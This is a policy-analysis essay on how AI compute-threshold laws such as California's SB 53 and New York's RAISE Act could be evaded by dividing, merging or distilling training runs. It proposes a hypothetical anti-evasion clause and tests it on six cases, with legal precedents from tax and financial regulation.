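Filing duties work only if the records behind them are reliable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to audit everything a company does with its chips. They want to verify an agreed slowdown in AI research, but the records would also help enforce a threshold.

Each company would log every job in GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). For research jobs, the log would include the owner, type of chip, dates, code and data, with links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. The company would then use AI and human reviewers to separate work that makes models more capable from everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps thirty projects it had classed as not improving capabilities.

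Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't robust enough against a company that wants to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. This figure comes from their analysis of possible attacks, and no company has tried the whole system.

If a 6% error applies to all of a company's computing, it could hide a covered model at a large company but not at a small one. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A laboratory with 20,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations a year, and 6% of that is 1.5 × 10^25, too little for a covered model. A company with 500,000 chips could perform 6.3 × 10^27, and 6% of that is 3.8 × 10^26, enough for three. For a large company, an auditor would have to follow the links between individual jobs instead of relying on the totals.

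Two of Dean and Larsen's main concerns are computing done outside the company and work misclassified as harmless. The first is another form of the sister-company problem, since even a complete and accurate log from one company won't show what the other trained. They suggest that companies first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, then move them to a channel with heavier liability. Even the first step would carry some legal risk, because California and New York penalise large developers for false statements about following their frameworks.

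### Seven years to a judgment

*Liberty Global* shows how long a dispute can take even when the parties agree on most of the facts. The company sold its Belgian business in December 2018 and sued for its refund in 2020. The trial court ruled against it in October 2023, and the appeals court did so in April 2026, more than seven years after the sale. McElroy, Forst and colleagues call the appeals court's ruling the first federal appellate decision on the codified doctrine in *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine*.

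OpenAI had released only the first of its GPT models when Liberty Global sold the business, and GPT-5 had been out for eight months when the appeals court ruled. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls about 2,000-fold over the 88 months between the sale and the decision. A model that took 10^26 operations when the dispute began could be matched by the time of the decision with about 5 × 10^22, or about $50,000 of computing. That rate is unlikely to hold exactly, but even at a halving every fourteen months, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the reduction would be nearly eighty-fold.

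The government can wait for a judgment before collecting disputed tax because it can recover the money later with interest. A developer can't run a pre-release safety test on a system that has been in use for seven years, so AI law needs orders that take effect during the dispute.

British merger law offers a useful example. The Competition and Markets Authority can order companies to keep their businesses separate while it investigates their merger, and in 2021 it fined Facebook £50.5 million for breaking such an order. An AI regulator could similarly order two sister companies not to merge their weights for ninety days. If the model is already in use, the order could instead require the developer to carry out the ordinary safety duties until the dispute ends. At $6 million a year, ninety days of those duties would cost about $1.5 million, and imposing them would be much less drastic than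 withdrawing the product.

The amended RAISE Act mentions no remedy for the attorney general other than civil penalties. The RAISE Act 2.0 bill would add court orders to halt dangerous activity, including limits on releasing a model in New York. It would also let DIGIT restrict the computing used for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The power to restrict computing is far broader than enforcing a threshold requires, and a legislature could adopt temporary orders without including it.

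Presumptions can also shorten a case by requiring the better-informed side to produce evidence first. If a developer kept no compute logs, missed a required filing or refused access to its weights, the regulator could presume that related runs belonged together, and the developer could use its own records to rebut that. A statute should state whether the developer must only produce some evidence or must also persuade the court, because judges may otherwise choose the lighter burden. The heavier burden is fair when the developer destroyed records it was legally required to keep, but not when the missing records belong to an independent company it doesn't control.

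### Limits on penalties and delegation

American courts limit a regulator's power to punish people under an unclear rule. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings that broadcasters had aired indecent material, because the agency had tightened its policy after the broadcasts. If an AI regulator decided in 2028 that a common training method was evasive, it would face the same objection if it tried to fine a developer for using the method in 2027.

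Advance rulings would make the clause easier to defend. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village's licensing rules for shops that sold drug paraphernalia, noting that a business may be able to ask the authorities what a rule means before acting. A regulator that refuses to answer such questions, as the IRS does on economic substance, weakens that defense.

Courts also tend to read penalties narrowly. In *Bittner* (2023), a man had failed to file annual reports on his foreign bank accounts for five years. The government wanted $10,000 for each account, or $2.72 million, but the Supreme Court allowed only $10,000 for each missing report, or $50,000. New York's attorney general could have the same trouble counting a silent developer's violations, so the statute should define what counts as a single violation.

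An AI statute that carries criminal as well as civil penalties needs more carefully drafted definitions. The Supreme Court said in *Leocal* (2004) that a statute has the same meaning in criminal and civil cases, and that courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. If deliberate evasion is punishable by prison, courts could therefore read a definition more narrowly even when the regulator is only using it to require a safety test. Drafters can avoid this by leaving out criminal penalties or giving them a separate, narrower definition.

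The last limit applies mainly to federal law. For forty years, federal courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view. They would not automatically defer today to the CFTC's reading of "willful" to include recklessness.

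Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. A federal AI statute should therefore expressly authorize the regulator to decide by rule which arrangements count as evasion, and should set limits on that power. If the statute just banned "evasion" and left the agency to interpret it, each court would decide for itself what the term means.

State courts follow their own rules. New York's highest court struck down a state council's smoking restrictions in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), partly because the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject. DIGIT would face that precedent if it tried to restore the distillation clause by rule. A rule requiring compute filings would be safer, since the act expressly mentions additional reporting.

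A regulator with an express power must still follow the right procedure when using it. In *Mann Construction* (2022), a federal appeals court set aside an IRS notice naming a tax scheme as reportable, because the agency had skipped public consultation. An AI regulator should expect to consult the public before adding a method to its list of suspicious arrangements. This will take months unless the statute provides a quicker route for temporary rules.

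### The case for bright lines alone

Some critics would avoid all this by using only the numerical threshold. Developers would then know their duties before starting a training run, which is the predictability tax groups wanted in *Liberty Global*.

Another objection is that vague clauses cost small companies proportionately more than large ones. A large laboratory can pay lawyers to analyse a vague clause for every training run, but a small company may drop a useful project instead. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes a similar argument about the level of a proposed federal threshold, 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said in November that large laboratories could absorb the expense more easily than smaller rivals.

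The fear of selective enforcement is harder to answer. An administration that disliked one laboratory could call its training plan evasive and ignore a similar plan from a competitor. There are too few developers for a court to find a statistical pattern of bias, and American judges rarely accept selective enforcement as a defence. Written reasons, approval by the agency's head and an outside panel would make the abuse more visible but wouldn't rule it out.

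An aggregation rule would burden honest developers less than a lower compute threshold would. To cover two merged runs of 7 × 10^25 operations each with a threshold alone, a legislature would have to set it below 7 × 10^25. Every honest developer training an ordinary model with 8 × 10^25 operations would then have the same duties. An aggregation rule would cover the divided run without extending those duties to such developers. Combined with a safe harbour for low total compute, it would impose no burden on most startups.

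Bright lines are also less predictable than their supporters suggest, since the American laws leave it unclear whether compute used to generate training data counts toward the threshold. And a precise limit helps companies that want to design around it, as Nvidia did with the A800.

Only a limited number of developers have a reason to try evading the threshold, though. EconoTimes puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, ten times the American threshold, so their developers couldn't get below it by trimming a run slightly or dividing it in two. Evasion is more likely with models somewhat above 10^26 and distilled versions of leading models, and a purpose test allows most honest distillation anyway. A state with almost no enforcement staff may therefore do better to begin with aggregation and compulsory filing, which it can apply to everyone in the same way. It could add a purpose test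 once its office can read a training plan and explain publicly why one developer's plan is evasive and another's is not.

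## A specimen clause tested on six cases

A state with few staff might begin with aggregation and filing, but the clause below combines all the tools to show drafters how they fit together. The clause is hypothetical. It assumes a statute that covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts heavier duties on developers whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

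1. Purpose. The compute threshold exempts developers whose models are less capable or cheaper to build. Dividing one project between runs or companies does not earn that exemption. A developer may stop a run early, distil a model or use a more efficient training method for any reason, and none of these choices is by itself an evasion under part 4.

   *Precedent: the House committee's list of protected business choices in American tax law.*

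2. Related runs. A model's training compute is the total of all operations that the developer, its affiliates and anyone working with them under an agreement or understanding used to train weights that contribute materially to the model. Shared training counts once. Other runs count only if they formed part of a common plan to build the model. The regulator may presume such a plan if the runs took place within twelve months and shared staff or funding, and the developer may rebut this. A teacher model's training does not count towards its student.

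   *Precedent: the step transaction doctrine.*

3. Attribution. A company shares a laboratory's duties for a model, and its revenue counts with the laboratory's, if it can make or block the decisions that most affect the model's risks and has a significant financial stake in the model. A veto that works only on safety grounds does not count. No contract can shift these duties to someone else.

   *Precedent: the accounting test of power and economic stake in FAS 167.*

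4. Evasive arrangements. The regulator may treat a model or developer as covered, even outside the ordinary definition, if it proves that an arrangement functions as an evasion and includes a contrived step with no substantial reason apart from this statute and similar laws. This includes arrangements abroad if somebody directs them from this country or people here use the model or its output. Labels and documents are relevant but not decisive. Fines require wilfulness, which includes recklessness.

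   *Precedent: the CFTC's swap rules and the Volcker Rule.*

5. Equivalent models. The regulator may designate a model by name if tests show that it matches a covered reference model, within a published margin, in an ability that could cause catastrophic harm. Duties begin on designation. A developer below the revenue threshold owes the ordinary duties and must test for the most dangerous abilities.

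   *Precedent: designation under the EU's AI Act.*

6. Disclosure. A developer that, with its affiliates, uses more than 5 × 10^25 operations for training in twelve months must file a plan beforehand and the actual figures within thirty days afterwards. It must name any teacher model, any plan to merge weights, and anyone who can approve or block training or release. Full disclosure protects it from fines for the arrangement it described.

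   *Precedent: Britain's duty to report tax schemes and Canada's relief for early disclosure.*

7. Safe harbour. Parts 2 and 4 do not apply to a developer that, with its affiliates and partners, used less than 5 × 10^25 operations for training over two years and did not build on an older model of its own. Anyone may ask for a binding ruling on a real plan, and the regulator must answer within sixty days.

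   *Precedent: the CFTC's safe harbours and its procedure for interpreting contracts.*

The legislature should enact part 4 itself. Congress ordered the CFTC to write the swap version, in the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Authority to define terms*, but California's and New York's AI laws don't order any agency to write one. The ban on shifting duties by contract adapts a provision in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* that would have voided contracts passing a developer's liability to its customers.

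Part 7's rulings follow section 1.8 of the swap rules, which lets anyone ask the CFTC and the SEC whether a contract is a swap (Code of Federal Regulations, *Electronic signatures, acknowledgments and verifications*, 2014). According to the eCFR, those rules also say that a company's hedging swaps don't count towards registration as a dealer unless they are connected with activity "structured to evade designation as a swap dealer". The clause omits this condition, which would make part 7's safe harbour uncertain for little benefit, since a developer that used less than 5 × 10^25 operations in total couldn't have divided a covered run.

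### Divided and extended training

In case 1, two sister companies each train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and their parent averages the weights into one stronger model. Part 2 adds the runs together, so the merged model's total is 1.6 × 10^26 and the parent is its developer. The regulator needs the compute logs and all three sets of weights, but it doesn't have to show that anyone planned the merger. The parent's best defence would be that one model contributed almost nothing, for example because it made up only 1% of the average.

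The existing state laws handle this case less well. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. None of the three companies did so alone. New York has a better argument, because New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could treat the companies as one developer, but it would still have to show that they had trained one model instead of two. Counting the averaging of weights as a later modification wouldn't be enough to meet the threshold, because averaging takes hardly any computing power.

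In case 2, a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later trains it with another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. SB 53's wording already counts later training, and the regulator only has to produce the logs. SB 1047 would probably have missed this model. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the vetoed bill seemed to count fine-tuning only if the starting model was already covered.

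The best defence in case 2 is that somebody else trained the original model. Suppose a start-up downloaded it and did only the last 2 × 10^25 operations. Under a literal reading of SB 53, there would then be a frontier model but no frontier developer, because the definition of a model includes the original training run, while the definition of a developer counts the computing power that person used. Part 2 leaves an unrelated company's training out of both totals. If the improved model is dangerous, the regulator can still designate it under part 5.

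### Two cheaper models

In case 3, a covered developer distils a cheaper model with 3 × 10^24 operations. Part 1 protects the choice to distil, so part 4 doesn't apply. Part 2 doesn't apply either, because it excludes the teacher's training. Without that exclusion, a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could bring all its students over the threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone.

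That leaves part 5, which requires the regulator to prove that the student matches a reference model in a dangerous ability. If it does, designation is likely. This would be a relatively small burden for the developer, which already has a safety framework and people to run the tests. The developer's best defence is a test result showing that the student lost the relevant ability during distillation.

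Earlier proposals would have missed this model. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the model cost $3 million to train, which is below the $5 million minimum in the distillation clause that the New York State Senate passed in 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold when applying the threshold to distilled models, but that would raise this model's compute to 3 × 10^25 operations, still below the threshold.

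In case 4, an unrelated start-up uses better methods and 2 × 10^25 operations to match a covered model. It hasn't divided anything or taken any contrived step, and no other company directs it. It also falls below the filing threshold in part 6, so the regulator may first hear of the model from published test scores. Only part 5 can cover it, and the regulator must prove a match in a dangerous ability. General benchmark results aren't enough. If the regulator succeeds, the start-up owes the ordinary duties and the extra tests from then on.

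Yew and colleagues describe a similar problem with crops. When the EU began regulating genetically modified seeds, some producers used radiation and chemicals to create unregulated plants with similar qualities. Those producers were avoiding a rule. The start-up may simply be good at training models, but Part 5 treats it the same as a developer that is avoiding the rule.

The start-up's best defence is that the legislature meant to exclude it, which would be a strong argument under California's present law. SB 53's findings mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, and state that these companies' models may one day need "additional legislation". California State Assembly's *SB 53* adds that amendments excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. But if California enacted part 5, part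 5 would be that additional legislation, and the start-up would have to argue about its test scores instead.

### A financed laboratory and a foreign subsidiary

In case 5, a laboratory with $400 million in revenue uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model. A firm with $40 billion in revenue pays for the training with a single annual payment, hosts the model and has the exclusive right to offer it to customers. The laboratory already owes the ordinary duties, so the dispute is about the heavier ones.

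Part 3 applies if the firm has both a stake and power. Its funding and sales income prove the stake. The exclusive licence is the best evidence of power, because nobody else can offer the model if the firm declines to. Assuming the contract leaves that choice to the firm, the regulator would probably attribute the model to it, count its revenue and apply the heavier duties to both companies.

The firm would reply that it is only a customer and a host. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's act as excluding companies that only use, license or host other developers' models. But Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates under California's law could include major investors. The first reading is about who counts as a developer and the second is about whose revenue counts, and neither settles the position of a firm that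 has extensive contract rights but no shares.

In case 6, a company moves the training of a model of the same size to its subsidiary in a country without an AI law, while its employees at home use the model. The subsidiary is already a frontier developer under the text of both New York's and California's laws. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's has no such limit. But a state may be unable to get records or money from a company abroad. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, makes this point about Chinese developers with no presence in the United States.

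Part 3 lets the regulator deal with the parent, a domestic company. The regulator must prove that the parent benefits from the model and can direct the subsidiary's decisions, which is usually easy when the subsidiary is wholly owned. It doesn't have to prove why the training moved, as it would under part 4. The parent's best defence is that a state has no right to regulate training in another country. The state could answer that the duties fall on a domestic company, for a model used domestically.

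The clause doesn't help against a foreign laboratory with no local parent. Burgher Gray already complains that New York's act burdens domestic developers and leaves foreign rivals practically untouched. Part 3 would increase that difference, because it would cover a domestic group wherever it trained its models.

### Results

| Case | Part | What the regulator must prove | Likely result | Best defence |
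|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sister companies merge models | 2 | Both runs contributed materially to the weights | Covered at 1.6 × 10^26 | One run contributed almost nothing |
| 2. Further training | 2 | The compute of both stages | Covered at 1.1 × 10^26 | An unrelated company trained the original |
| 3. Distilled model | 5 | A match in a dangerous ability | Designated if tests show a match | The ability was lost in distillation |
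| 4. Efficient start-up | 5 | A match in a dangerous ability | Designated, with mainly ordinary duties | The test scores don't prove a match |
| 5. Financed laboratory | 3 | The firm's power and stake | Heavier duties for both companies | The firm is only a customer and host |
| 6. Foreign subsidiary | 3, with 4 in reserve | The parent's power and stake | Parent covered | The state can't regulate training abroad |

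SB 53's criteria for revising its definitions are a useful check on these results. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Cases 1 and 2 do well on the first two criteria, since a developer can add up its planned runs. Cases 3 and 4 do badly on the first, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. Case 5 does badly on the third, because the companies can read their own contract but outsiders can't.

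### Changing one fact

Cases 4 and 5 are the closest. Suppose the contract in case 5 required the firm to offer every model within thirty days of receiving it from the laboratory, and to keep offering it until the laboratory withdrew it. The firm would still pay for the training, host the model and earn most of the income, but it would no longer decide whether customers could use the model. Part 3 wouldn't apply, so the laboratory would have revenue of $400 million and owe only the ordinary duties.

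One sentence in a contract would therefore remove the heavier duties from an identical model. Lawyers would soon learn to include it, so the regulator should also check what the companies do. If the laboratory had twice postponed a release at the firm's request, the firm would still have power in practice.

In the earlier example, with a five-point margin and a 4,000-task test, a score of 68% against the reference model's 70% was enough to prove a match. If the start-up's model in case 4 solved 66% instead, the gap would be between about two and six points. That range extends past the five-point margin, so the regulator couldn't designate the model.

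The difference between those two results is 80 tasks. A larger test could also change the outcome. With 20,000 tasks, a score of 66% would put the gap at about 3.1 to 4.9 points, and the regulator would have proved a match. But writing 20,000 good tasks on biological weapons would be extremely difficult. A start-up close to the margin would have strong reason to dispute individual tasks, so the regulator should settle how it will choose them before it tests anyone.

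### Drafting mistakes

The downloaded model in case 2 exposed a mismatch between the definitions of a model and a developer. Case 2 also shows a problem with counting all later training. A developer that had used 9.9 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold if it used another 1.5 × 10^24 to make its model refuse dangerous requests, so it might skip that work. Pistillo and Villalobos think counting such training is undesirable, and their 15% minimum would exclude it, but would also exclude more than 10^25 operations of ordinary improvement. A smaller exemption, of perhaps 2% for safety training that the regulator can verify, would work better.

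Part 2 also lacks a starting date for the duties. In case 2, the total crosses the threshold halfway through the further training. A firm that crosses the swap-dealer threshold must apply for registration within two months after the end of the month in which it crosses. An AI developer given the same grace period could release its model without the required report, so any grace period should end at release.

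A loosely written list of protected choices could defeat part 5. If part 1 simply said that developers may distil models for any reason, the developer in case 3 would claim that the regulator couldn't designate the distilled model. The specimen avoids this by protecting the listed choices only from a finding of evasion under part 4.

Case 4 shows a gap in the penalties. The civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents in SB 53 and New York's amended act apply only to large frontier developers. If either state added part 5 and changed nothing else, the start-up would have to publish a transparency report but would face no such penalty for failing to do so. The legislature would have to amend the penalty section too, preferably with smaller fines for smaller companies.

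New York's disclosure rule is circular in case 5. Only a large frontier developer must file a statement of who owns it, but the laboratory is large only if the state can show that another company's revenue counts. The laboratory can therefore withhold the information that might show it should have filed. If it were publicly traded, even a full statement would list only owners with at least half of the company. Part 6 avoids this problem by basing the duty to file on compute and covering contracts as well as shares. The New York section also penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but the act never defines that term.

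Case 6 depends on the word "deploy", which in both states means making a model available to a third party. If the foreign subsidiary's only user is its parent, the group could argue that there is no third party and so no transparency report is due. The definition should include supplying a model to an affiliate in the state.

In a variation on case 1, an accredited New York university trains one of the two models as academic research and gives the weights to a company, which merges them with its own. New York's act exempts such universities when they are doing academic research, so the company might argue that half the computing was exempt. The act should excuse the university from the duties but still count its computing towards the company's total if the two had planned together to merge the models.

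A company may also describe the same facts differently to different authorities. Yew and colleagues recount how Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car to get a tax break, then took out the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under environmental rules. The sister companies in case 1 might likewise claim a research tax credit for one joint project while telling the AI regulator that they had two. Part 6 should require developers to disclose how they described the project to other authorities.
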